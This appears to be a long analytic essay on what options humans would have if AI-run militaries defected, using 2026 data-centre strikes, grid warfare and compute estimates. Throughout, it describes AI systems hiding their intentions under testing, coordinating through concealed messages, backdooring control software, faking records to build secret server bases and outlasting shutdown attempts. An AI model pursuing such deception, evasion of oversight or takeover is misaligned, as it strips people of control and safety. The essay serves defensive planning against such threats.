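# What force humans would have left if AI-operated militaries and police stopped obeying

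## The scenario, and what an option must do to count

An AI-operated force is a military or police unit in which AI systems run the sensing, the movement and the use of weapons, with few or no human operators. Defection means that the AI systems running these forces stop obeying their human commanders and act together for their own ends. A residual option is any use or threat of force still open to people after defection. People might destroy data centres, the buildings full of computers where the largest AI models are trained and mostly run. They might cut electricity or communications, set off a nuclear explosion high above the ground to damage electronics, withhold labour and supplies, or fight with weapons that humans still crew and aim. No army has defected in this sense, so the evidence on every option comes from related cases.

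Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the consequences of advanced AI, described this scenario in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published in 2023 as *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In his account, rival powers that distrust each other build automated industry and then automated armies, because each fears being helpless against the other. Meanwhile, the AI systems running the whole effort have slipped out of human control without anyone noticing. Then someone gives the largely automated military an order, "the order is not obeyed", and people have nothing that can defeat that force, which may be only months old.

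That last step assumes that the robots and weapons under AI control already far exceed everything that humans control directly, and that AI controls the factories too. Shulman told Patel that at an earlier stage people could still physically destroy the servers, at least until the AI systems had infrastructure that could run without humans or had taken control of society. The options humans have left therefore matter most before that point. They may also matter in a state that has automated unevenly, such as one that has plenty of armed drones but still relies on people to run its power stations and repair shops.

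### How automated armed forces are now

Machines already do much of the killing in Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, gave a figure of 95 percent (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Livingstone (2026) describes the front line as "increasingly held by machines" in *‘We don’t have infantry’*.

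But people fly those machines. CSIS counts three to six people in a typical strike by one small first-person-view drone: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides. Nobody has fielded a drone that does the whole job alone, though Russia has come closest. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, likewise finds that the vast majority of unmanned systems in the war are far from autonomous.

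Targeting software has advanced faster than the drones. According to an American intelligence official cited by Steckler, computer vision raised the output of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding a large language model raised it to 5,000.

The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. On 2 December 2026, Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on the next steps towards a command that the defence secretary had proposed two months earlier. Steckler expects bureaucracy, culture and a weak industrial base to slow this expansion in peacetime, but expects a total war with an equal power to remove most of those barriers. The scenario therefore describes a future force, and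 how soon it could exist depends partly on whether such a war happens.

### Why many units might defect at once

AI-operated units could turn together because they would share models and software. Thousands of vehicles might run copies of one model, and copies with the same hidden disposition would tend to choose the same moment to rebel. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that an attacker or a rogue AI could exploit a flaw common to many robots and take control of millions of them through a software update. They had civilian robots in mind, but the same could happen to any fleet that takes its updates from one place. Shulman adds that AI systems that helped write the control software could have left it open on purpose, and that they could coordinate through encrypted messages or through hints in ordinary documents that no human would notice. *The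 Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper on military AI agents, describes how commanders might lose control of a group without any conspiracy. One compromised agent behaves oddly, its neighbours become defensive and harder to correct, this makes them look odd in turn, and the reaction spreads until commanders have lost the group, although each agent responded sensibly to what it saw. But Shulman also points out that plotters would have to keep performing well under constant human testing, including when asked for plans to suppress a robot rebellion, a handicap no human conspiracy has faced.

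Defection is collective and serves the machines' own ends, so refusing one order does not count. Shulman argued in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that automated forces ought to refuse illegal orders, such as an order to join a coup.

The defection can also be partial. If one manufacturer's drones stop obeying while the rest of the force still does, commanders have working machines, human crews and a supply system to use against them, and the task resembles putting down a mutiny. In a near-total defection, the government has only a small number of human-crewed units left and cannot safely trust any networked system it owns. Partial defection is more likely today because military software is fragmented. CSIS complains that each American service builds its own command software and each drone maker ships another, and it recommends a single layer that could direct any drone bought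 by any service. The military case for a single layer is strong, but one failure in it could then affect far more of the force.

Near-total defection also removes a very old safeguard. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that military force has always required personnel, which spreads power because soldiers can refuse to take part. The paper is about human plotters who replace those soldiers with loyal machines, but forces that had defected wouldn't need willing soldiers either. If human refusal still had any effect, it would be among the people outside the ranks who deliver fuel and repair engines.

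### What AI-operated forces depend on

| Input | What it does for AI-operated forces | What would soften its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Run the largest models, which plan, assign targets and coordinate units | Smaller models on the vehicles; computers elsewhere |
| Onboard computing | Lets a drone, vehicle or robot act without a link to a data centre | Spare machines; a supply of new chips |
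| Electricity and fuel | Drive computers, factories, chargers and engines | Generators, batteries and stored fuel |
| Data links | Carry orders, sensor pictures and software updates | More autonomy on board; other channels |
| Munitions and new machines | Replace what each strike uses up | Stockpiles; automated factories |
| Repair and spare parts | Keep vehicles, servers and power supplies working | Robots that can do the repairs |

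Much will depend on how far the first two inputs can substitute for each other. CSIS distinguishes autonomy on a single platform from the orchestration software above it, which merges sensor feeds, assigns tasks and may eventually direct thousands of machines at once. Shulman gave the example of a model whose weights, the numbers that make it up, fill 80 terabytes, at a time when a leading chip had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory. Holding that model would take 500 to 1,000 chips, more than any drone can carry. But a model that only has to steer a weapon doesn't need most of a general model's knowledge, and engineers can distil the useful part into a much smaller model.

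Steckler reports that the best object-detection models now available for small onboard devices perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, and that models able to reason about a situation take far longer on a drone than a battle allows. Larger, more expensive vehicles may be able to carry the computing hardware they need. With 2026 technology, a defected force that lost its data centres would probably keep some ability to find and hit targets but lose much of its ability to plan and coordinate. This gap could close quickly, since closing it mostly requires better software and chips.

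Data links are the most obvious weakness of current drones. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link to the operator, most drones crash or drift away. Militaries counter jamming with onboard autonomy, and each improvement in it also makes a drone harder for its owners to stop. Some Ukrainian units instead connect the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect.

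The last two rows of the table are about replacing and repairing equipment. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS, and a force that used them at that rate would need factories to replace them almost at once. Those factories would need suppliers too. Steckler notes that the United States could not mass-produce autonomous drones without alternatives to Chinese components, and that these alternatives do not yet exist. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that his worry about the loyalty of automated armies did not much apply to existing systems, because tanks, planes and robots did not yet do their own maintenance. If robots take over the repair trades, Vermeer and colleagues warn, trained people may also be in short supply when a country needs them to restore its services.

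### Four tests for a residual option

Many actions would hurt an AI-operated force, but an action counts as a residual option only if it meets four conditions.

1. Feasibility: people can still carry it out, against opposition from the forces that have defected.
2. Reach: it takes away something that those forces depend on.
3. Recovery: the forces cannot quickly repair or replace the loss.
4. Relative harm: it hurts them more than it hurts humans.

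*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) sets the test of relative harm as a condition for using a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. The attack would have to damage the AI's ability to threaten people more than it damaged people's ability to keep responding. Vermeer feared that the AI might recover from backups, or through shielded robots, after humans had wrecked the computers, telephones and power supplies they needed to fight it. The same reasoning applies equally to a blackout or a strike by dock workers.

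This test measures only fighting capacity, though. An option could pass it and still kill more people than any government should accept, so passing is a minimum requirement and the death toll needs a separate judgement.

A side's endurance is how long it can keep fighting after it loses a given input, such as electricity. Removing an input helps humans only if they can fight on without it for longer than the AI side can. The loss must also outlast the AI side's endurance, so it matters how quickly that side can recover the input.

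In an invented example, a blackout would stop the AI-operated forces after 20 days, when their generators run out of fuel, but organised human resistance would collapse after 10, because the water supply and food deliveries had failed. Cutting the power would then help the AI side. If the two numbers were swapped, the blackout would help the humans, provided it lasted more than 10 days. If the AI side restored its power on day 8, the blackout would have harmed both sides without giving either an advantage.

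The answer depends on the input. Computing looks like a better thing to take away than power on this measure, because infantry can fight for a long time without a data centre but a city cannot live for long without electricity. A force that loses an input usually fights worse for a while before it stops. AI systems that planned their defection could also choose the day and fill the fuel tanks first. Shulman expects them to wait, if they can, while humans go on building the infrastructure the AI systems need. If they waited until they were self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and robots could maintain, power and replace themselves without human workers, the AI side could probably go without almost any input for longer than humans could.

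### A rogue AI, a rival's project and a defected army

Vermeer's paper comes closest to the question, but it considers a rogue AI that has spread, or soon will, across the world's computers and can survive without human maintainers. He therefore considered only measures that could reach the whole globe and that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He ruled out cutting the power to particular data centres and bombing power or computing facilities, because neither seemed likely to scale to the entire world. A defected army has vehicles, depots and bases, and much of its computing may be in one country. Measures that are hopeless against a dispersed program may be enough against such an army, so Vermeer's generally gloomy findings do not settle what humans could do to stop one.

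In another respect, the defected army is the harder opponent. Vermeer assumes a government whose own forces still obey, with warheads it can launch and officials it can send to take over a network operator. After a defection, the government would have lost some of those means and would be under attack from the forces it had lost. People could also face both problems at once, if military AI systems that had broken with their commanders copied themselves onto computers abroad.

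The literature on deterrence covers how one government might discourage, sabotage or outlast a rival state's AI project. A recent example, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes that the United States make its own AI industry more resilient and find ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled forces. In that setting, each side has a government that can bargain and a population it presumably wants to protect, and an attack lands on foreign soil. Defected forces have no citizens to lose, and their data centres, power lines and fuel depots would stand among the people trying to defeat them.

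## Destroying data centres

The largest AI models run in data centres that are huge, visible from space and slow to build. Destroying them would hurt people less than a blackout, so the main doubts are whether attackers could reach enough of them and whether the AI could recover. An army that has already defected may need very little computing power, so attackers would have to find nearly all the computers it could use.

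### How concentrated AI computing is

The research organisation Epoch AI compiles a public database, *AI data centers*, from satellite images and permits. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites, which held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing. It now covers 99. At full capacity, with cooling included, those 99 sites would together draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand, and buildings that use so much power are hard to hide.

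Analysts often count AI computing capacity in units of one H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for data centres. The world had the equivalent of around 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Josh You, 2026). The largest site holds the equivalent of almost 1.5 million. The five largest together hold about 4.9 million, almost a quarter of the May total, though their share must be lower now because the total has grown. Companies can build a working site of this kind on empty land in under two years. The record capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

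Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A government that could still reach these five companies, and whose technicians could still enter the buildings, might shut down much of that capacity in an orderly way and bomb only the sites whose owners refused.

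But by the same figures, a strike on every site that Epoch had mapped by September would miss more than half of the world's AI computing. Governments presumably know of more sites, but a list that covers 90 percent of the computing would be much longer than one that covers 40 percent.

Military models, too, may share buildings with civilian services. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the Pentagon's main cloud contract and its joint command networks run on the same commercial infrastructure that serves banks and ride-hailing apps. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, told the same magazine that as drones and robots do more of the fighting, enemies may attack the distant command centres and data centres that control them. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) also considers it plausible that states will target the data centres that train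 and run each other's military AI, and compares this to the Cold War lists of airfields and missile silos. After a defection, the government would draw up such a list for its own territory. It should have much better information than a foreign enemy, at least about the sites it paid for.

### Why AI systems would want protected sites first

AI systems planning a revolt would know about this weakness too. In a scenario published in 2022, AI systems with roughly human abilities are running in very large numbers across the economy and coordinate against people. If their intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are, and the number of running AI systems would collapse. So they would behave well for as long as they had to, and before revolting they would acquire an "AI headquarters", property they controlled where they could safely run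 servers, do research and build weapons.

AI systems could get a headquarters in several ways. Human allies, whether persuaded, paid or threatened, could rent land and servers in their own names. The AI systems could also take over a company's servers from within and fake the records so that the owners saw only ordinary work. If they already operated drones and other military equipment, they could defend territory themselves or make a deal with a government that would defend it for them. A small area, possibly underground, could hold a very large number of AI systems, which could also spread across many sites. The headquarters would grow until people hesitated to attack it.

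The 2022 argument is a speculative sketch about AI systems that start with no territory. A defected army, by contrast, would start with bases, guards and air defences. A computer room on one of those bases would already be a small headquarters, without anyone having to rent it under a false name.

Hidden data centres would be harder to destroy. A government knows where its bases are, and it usually knows who installed the computers there. The danger would come from sites it doesn't know about, which AI systems that helped run military procurement could have had years to set up. A strike that destroyed every known site would then leave intact the computing that the AI side had chosen to protect.

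### The Gulf strikes of 2026

The best evidence of what happens when someone bombs working data centres comes from Iran's war with the United States and Israel. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and an explosion nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Kahn describes this as probably the first deliberate air attack on data centres.

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides each region into "availability zones", physically separate data centres with their own power, cooling and networking, so that one can fail without taking the region down. The strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*), but the design allowed for the loss of only one. Basic computing, storage and database services failed. Three large UAE banks, two payments firms and the ride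 and delivery app Careem reported disruptions. Besides the direct damage from the weapons, the strikes cut power inside the sites, and water used to fight the fires ruined equipment.

Iran attacked the Bahrain site again a few weeks later, and another strike followed in early April. AWS estimated at that stage that repairs would take "several months", according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026) reported that on 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps announced a further attack on AWS in Bahrain. Satellite images taken that month showed damage at two sites there.

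The estimate of several months proved too optimistic. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore anything held only in Bahrain, where it had "exhausted every option", according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). One of the three UAE zones was also beyond recovery. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what even AWS's most redundant regional services could withstand. AWS is replacing the infrastructure but has not said when its services will return.

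Cheap drones and a few missiles put large commercial sites out of use for more than six months. The feasibility of such attacks and the slow recovery from them are encouraging for anyone who hopes to stop an AI-operated force by destroying data centres.

The strikes were less effective at stopping the work those sites had been doing. Most customers resumed operations in other AWS regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS had told them to send their traffic to Europe, the United States or Asia. The customers in the worst position were banks, hospitals and government agencies whose national laws forbade them to move data abroad (Christian 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*), but a defected army would ignore those laws.

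The military effect of the attacks is unknown. Iran said it had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported enemy military and intelligence work, and the American military does run some of its work on AWS. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, was part of a system that helped to select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*. AWS hosts the unclassified version of Claude for the military, but the United States has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations. An Air Force contractor told reporters that more sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States. American strikes on Iran were still going on in early September. Iran may have missed the computing that the strikes depended on, or the Americans may have moved it, and either explanation would count against destroying data centres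 as an option.

Iran also had advantages that people would lack after a defection. It was a working state with a large arsenal, and was firing at commercial buildings with no air defences of their own. People would have to use whatever weapons they could still crew and trust, against sites guarded by the forces that had defected. But a government acting on its own soil might have staff inside the data centres, which Iran did not have at Amazon's.

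The attacks have made protection more attractive. *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, cites a security firm's estimate that perimeter walls and shielding for servers would add about 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data centre. Underground bunkers hardened against nuclear attack cost more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, according to Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, and some companies have begun to build in them. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported in September that the UAE is considering underground sites too. Burying military data centres is a sensible defence against Iranian missiles, but it would also make them harder for the state itself to destroy if the AI systems running there defected.

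### How long strikes would set back an AI project

Most of the published thinking about attacks on data centres concerns rival states. The best-known case is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important area. They therefore expect states to stop each other by force, through cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that training needs. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates and examines their argument.

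Many of the objections are political, with critics questioning whether a state would bomb a nuclear-armed rival's computers and risk retaliation. After a defection, this concern would mostly not apply, because the government would be attacking sites in its own country and the war would already have started. The AI side might still threaten to retaliate.

The practical objections to attacking a rival's data centres would also apply to attacking those of a defected army. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such attacks would slow AI down without halting it, because better algorithms, better chips and methods for training across many locations will eventually make very large data centres unnecessary. It adds that a rival would start to hide its work, so an attacker might fire at the wrong building. People fighting a defected army would face the same risk, and a mistake would use up weapons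 they might not be able to replace.

A 2026 quantitative model estimates how long strikes on data centres would delay a rival's AI development. It starts with the amount of computing needed to train an AI system at some dangerous level, then forecasts how fast the United States and China will add chips and how fast better algorithms will reduce the number required. It then removes part of the rival's computing and calculates how much later the rival would reach that level. The user can vary the share destroyed, whether the attack includes chip factories, whether the strikes continue, and whether the rival pools its surviving computing.

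| What the attacker destroys | Result in the strike model |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90 percent of existing computing, once | Very little delay, because each year adds more computing than the last |
| Chip factories only | A peak delay nearly ten times longer, but only if the attack comes early |
| Existing computing and chip factories together | Not much more peak delay, but later attacks still work |
| Both, followed by 90 percent of new computing every month | A much larger effect than any single round of strikes |

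The model suggests a delay of roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay longer than three years. Even this would take strikes on several dozen sites, each possibly with several buildings, and Epoch's figures suggest that the number of sites could be higher.

Attacking data centres achieves less if the government pools the computing that survives. In ordinary times a country's chips belong to many companies, and the leading AI project doesn't use most of them. In the model, a government can respond to an attack by giving the leading developer nine-tenths of all surviving computing, which the developer then uses entirely for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the combined strike on data centres and factories. After a lighter attack, the leading project can even end up with more computing than it would have had in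 peacetime. Epoch AI has pointed out that the top AI companies do not use most of the world's AI computing, so there would be plenty to pool.

All of these numbers measure delays to AI development, not whether forces already in the field would stop fighting. If a defected army's present models are good enough to win with, a three-year delay in building the next one would make no difference to the war.

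Two of the model's assumptions also change after a defection. The first is that the victim keeps building data centres on schedule. That takes construction workers, chip factories and money, most of which would be on the human side unless the AI systems were already self-sufficient. Lost computing would therefore take longer to replace than the model predicts, which helps the humans. But running a finished AI model takes far fewer chips than training a new one, so the AI systems could do much more with the chips that survived. This second effect looks larger, and it can be roughly estimated.

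### What a surviving tenth could run

If people destroyed 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, the equivalent of 2 million H100s would survive, by You's estimate. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Shulman's 80-terabyte model would fill about 1,000 of them, and 2 million could hold about 2,000 copies.

| Share of world stock destroyed | H100-equivalents left | Copies of an 80-terabyte model |
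|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20,000,000 | 20,000 |
| 90% | 2,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 200,000 | 200 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 20 |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 2 |

Ukraine's consumption of drones gives a sense of how many copies of an AI an army would need. Ukraine uses 300,000 drones a month, or 10,000 a day. If 2,000 copies planned a mission for each drone, each copy would plan five a day. That is a light load, especially as one copy can work on many requests at the same time.

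No army would control all the world's surviving computing, so a more realistic case is a force that holds one site as large as today's biggest and loses 90 percent of its chips. About 147,500 chips would remain, enough to run 147 copies of the AI. Each copy would have to plan 68 missions a day, or about one every 20 minutes, which still seems manageable.

A different method gives a much higher number. The 2022 headquarters argument assumes that running one AI system with human-level abilities takes about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. An H100 can perform roughly ten times as many, so 2 million of them could in theory run 20 million such systems, though chips in real use fall well short of their theoretical speed. The estimate of 2,000 is lower partly because it counts the memory needed to hold a huge model, while this one counts only arithmetic and assumes a much leaner model. Even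 2,000 systems would be enough to run a war.

The calculation understates the effect of the strikes in some ways. The chips that hold one copy of a very large model need fast connections to each other, so 1,000 surviving chips scattered across ten wrecked buildings may be useless. They also need power, cooling and people or machines to repair them. In the Gulf, flooding and failed cooling shut down data centres that Iran had not levelled. Strikes that hit 90 percent of the buildings might therefore disable considerably more than 90 percent of the usable computing.

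Even so, attackers would have to destroy 99.995 percent of the world's chips to leave too few for a single copy of the 80-terabyte model. No bombing campaign could plausibly achieve this. People would have a better chance of reducing the amount of computing that the defected force could reach. Most of the world's chips would belong to companies and governments with strong reasons to keep the AI systems out. If those owners could keep control of their machines, attackers would only have to destroy the sites that the force held or had broken into.

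This would require owners to notice an intrusion that the AI systems were trying hard to hide. It would also require governments abroad to cooperate quickly, and some might prefer to see a rival state lose its army.

### Copies, onboard chips and orbit

Attackers may not find the computing where they expect it, because someone has copied the model elsewhere, the weapon carries its own chips, or the computers are no longer on the ground.

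A model's weights are a file, so destroying the computers that run the model does not destroy copies stored elsewhere. Eighty terabytes fit on a handful of hard disks. AWS permanently lost only the data that customers had kept in one place, and AI systems that planned a defection would surely have made backups. Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which was common practice by late 2026, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people already have. A force that lost its military models could therefore try to replace them with a public one. The replacement would lack the old models' military training and their connections to weapons and sensors, so it might be clumsy for a while.

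A copy of a model's weights is no use in a fight until somebody loads it onto enough chips, which for the largest models means a cluster of hundreds. Open weights mostly protect the AI side against losing data, but not against losing hardware. Smaller models are less vulnerable to hardware losses because they run on far fewer chips, and far more places have a few chips than have a thousand.

The computers on board the vehicles are the hardest to reach. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* reports that many of the one-way attack drones Iran launched in 2026 were cheap designs that navigate autonomously and strike on command, and that the United States used its own drone modelled on them. Such drones can keep flying after a data centre is destroyed. But the AI models they can carry still lag well behind those in data centres, as Steckler found, and the drones depend on something else to choose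 the mission.

After a successful strike, a force that had loaded missions into its vehicles beforehand could keep hitting fixed targets such as power stations, bridges and government buildings. It would be much worse at fighting human units that moved, hid or did something unexpected. The remaining machines might therefore be more dangerous to cities than to soldiers, at least until they ran out of munitions or found new computers to direct them.

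Computers in orbit would be out of reach of almost any weapon that people could expect to keep, but they would be hard to repair and would need radio or laser links to direct anything on the ground. For now they are a minor worry, because all the large sites that Epoch AI tracks are on the ground and nothing in space comes close to holding a million chips. However, a much smaller system could hold a few copies of a large model, and the arithmetic above suggests that a few copies might be very useful to an army that had lost all the others.

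## Cutting electricity

A data centre stops when it has no electricity, so people who cut its power don't have to destroy nearly every chip inside, as they would if they bombed it. Cutting the power also leaves the computers intact for whoever regains control of them. But most of what people need to stay alive runs on the same grid, and large data centres can keep running for a while without grid power.

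### Disconnecting a site and destroying a grid

Grid operators can disconnect one customer, a district or a whole region by opening switches, and can restore power later by closing them. Destroying power stations and lines harms everyone who depended on them, and repairs can take years.

Grid operators already disconnect customers in emergencies. In February 2021 the Texas operator cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand to save the rest of its system, and Kazakhstan's state electricity company has cut off cryptocurrency miners during shortages. *Bypassing the Grid*, by Michael Thomas of the energy data firm Cleanview, describes a 2025 Texas law that lets the operator disconnect customers drawing more than 75 megawatts when the grid is under stress. The sites in Epoch AI's database would draw about 200 megawatts each on average, so the law would cover many of them. A data centre's staff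 can also cut its power with manual switches, which are meant for fires and electrical accidents and can shut down the backup supply too. Operators and staff can do all this without weapons as long as the defected forces don't hold the control room or the building.

Destroying a grid takes heavy weapons. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), a study of Ukraine's energy system by the Warsaw research institute OSW, found that drones generally carry too little explosive to destroy large facilities and that crews can usually repair the damage within about half a day. A ballistic missile can flatten a power station with one direct hit, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*. After a near-total defection, the government might have few missiles it could rely on, while the AI-operated forces might have many.

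Shutting down a whole region's power is dangerous even without fighting. OSW notes that repeated switching wears out equipment, and that on 31 January 2026 failures in Ukraine's weakened grid cascaded across seven regions and into Moldova. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) points out that nuclear power stations need a stable outside supply to cool their reactors, even when shut down. Disconnecting a single site avoids most of these problems.

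All of this assumes that people still control the switches. In December 2015, hackers took over systems at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to Global Rift. AI systems that already ran a grid's control rooms wouldn't have to break in. They could refuse to disconnect their own sites and black out the cities instead. People would then have to reach the equipment, possibly past armed guards, and switch it by hand, or destroy it. *AI Takeover Failsafes*, an online table of 16 last resorts against a hostile AI, includes keeping power grids physically separate from any network that AI can reach, but notes that most critical infrastructure is already networked.

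### What happens inside a data centre

When the grid fails, batteries power a data center until its generators start. *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center* finds that battery runtimes range from about one minute at the largest operators to 30 minutes at some older critical sites. An industry specialist quoted in DCD's *batteries of the future* has seen owners cut runtimes to five minutes over the past decade, and warns that an ageing battery may last only three.

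Diesel generators reach full power in 8 to 12 seconds, and on-site tanks hold enough fuel for 24 to 72 hours or more. These figures come from an unsigned comparison, *Diesel vs Gas Generator*, and are only a rough guide. A military site might well store more fuel. Commercial owners have had little reason to, because most outages last no more than a couple of hours. Once the tanks are empty, the site depends on deliveries. A one-gigawatt data centre at full load would burn roughly 7 million litres of diesel a day, or about 240 tanker loads, and people would almost certainly notice that many tankers.

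But the AI systems could make the fuel last longer by switching off some of the chips. If they switched off nine-tenths of the site, two days of fuel would last about 20 days. By the estimate in the section on data centres, a tenth of the largest existing site could still run more than 100 copies of a very large model, which might be enough to direct a war.

### Data centres with their own power plants

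A growing number of data centres don't need the grid. In mid-2026 Thomas counted 59 in the United States that planned to generate their own power, making up more than 25 percent of the country's planned data-centre capacity. Only about 2 gigawatts was running, at four projects. One Virginia data centre had taken all its electricity from its own gas turbines since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

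Developers have already passed the roughly 3 gigawatts that Cleanview expected by the end of 2026. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) gives Cleanview's autumn figures as 4.9 gigawatts operating, 15.8 under construction and more than 115 planned. If the operating plants supplied only the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, they would meet about a quarter of the sites' demand at full capacity. The true share must be lower, because some of the plants serve other data centres. *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) reports a commercial forecast that on-site plants will serve about 36 percent of the data-centre capacity added in the United States between 2026 and 2030.

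Developers are doing this because a grid connection can take years. Thomas suggests that the Texas disconnection law may also have encouraged them. If so, giving the operator the power to cut customers off also gave them a reason to avoid relying on the grid. Some sites will connect to the grid later, but they could keep their turbines as a backup.

Most of these plants burn gas from a pipeline and store none, so they can run indefinitely, but only while the gas flows. In practice, this means the gas company, rather than the electricity company, can cut the site's power. If its staff can still close a valve, people keep a reversible way to shut the site down. Bombing the gas supply looks much less promising. Russian strikes in October 2025 temporarily cut Ukraine's gas output by 40 to 60 percent, but OSW reports that production for the whole year fell by only about 7 percent.

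### Drones, vehicles and robots

A small attack drone flies for well under an hour on a charge, and a walking robot might work for a few hours. They are less vulnerable to a power cut than these times suggest, because they need very little electricity compared with a data centre. The table gives rough estimates, which assume a battery of 0.2 kilowatt-hours per drone, 500 watts per robot, 1.4 kilowatts per H100 chip with its cooling, and 0.3 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour.

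| What needs power | Electricity per day | Diesel per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 small attack drones | 20 kWh | 6 litres |
| 10,000 small attack drones, about Ukraine's daily use | 2,000 kWh | 600 litres |
| 1,000 walking robots working around the clock | 12,000 kWh | 3,600 litres |
| One copy of an 80-terabyte model, on 1,000 H100s | 34,000 kWh | 10,000 litres |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | 24 million kWh | 7 million litres |

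On these numbers, one 30,000-litre tanker could keep every small drone Ukraine uses charged for 50 days. A blackout would barely affect drones the AI side already had, but it would stop production of new ones at factories without their own power supply.

Larger vehicles and many long-range drones burn fuel. A blackout would affect them only later, after fuel pumps and refineries had stopped and depot stocks had run down. To stop the machines directly, people would have to cut off their fuel.

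### Russia's campaign against Ukraine's grid

Russia's air attacks on Ukraine's power system since October 2022 are the best evidence on how hard a national grid is to destroy. Before the invasion, Ukraine had roughly 38 gigawatts of dispatchable capacity (plants that can produce power on demand), according to the International Energy Agency. It lost 19 gigawatts in the first year through occupation, destruction and damage. More strikes in spring 2024 left it with 12 gigawatts, and engineers restored 3 before the next winter.

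The winter of 2025–26 was the worst so far. OSW estimates that strikes damaged or destroyed about 9 gigawatts of capacity, more than half of what had been available that autumn. In the first eight weeks of 2026, Russia aimed 300 missiles and more than 7,000 drones at the national grid operator's facilities alone. Some outages lasted more than 24 hours. In Kyiv, around 6,000 of the city's 11,000 apartment blocks lost their heating several times, for days at a time. Even so, OSW concluded that Russia had failed to paralyse the power system, and from mid-March households had no restrictions on some days.

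Crews restored about 1.4 gigawatts between December and January while the attacks continued, according to Green Deal Ukraina's *winter outlook 2025 2026* (2026), but a January appeal, *Request for help from the embassy January 2026*, reported that energy companies had run out of spare critical equipment. By early March, Ukraine had partly recovered 3.5 gigawatts and added about 900 megawatts of small, scattered generation, according to the energy minister in Kyrychenko's *Ukraine restores a third of its power generation capacity* (2026). Imports covered about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity use that winter. Russia avoided striking the nuclear power stations themselves, so the campaign doesn't show the most that an attacker could do.

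Ukraine's grid may be weaker now than at any earlier point. In August the energy minister estimated that Russia had destroyed or damaged more than 80 percent of the country's generating capacity since 2022, a total that includes plants engineers have since repaired. Bondarenko (2026, *Произвести можно 60 % от потребности*) reported in September that a former head of the grid operator put the country's output at 60 percent of what it needs. On 3 November Russia launched its largest attack on the energy system this year, with 289 drones, 59 cruise missiles and 17 ballistic missiles, and three thermal power stations stopped generating (Culverwell 2026, *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack*). Repeat strikes are now damaging equipment before crews can finish repairing it (Mukhina 2026, *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter*). By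 21 November the energy ministry had counted more than 1,000 strikes since September, and most regions had power only on an hourly schedule (ABC News 2026, *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter*).

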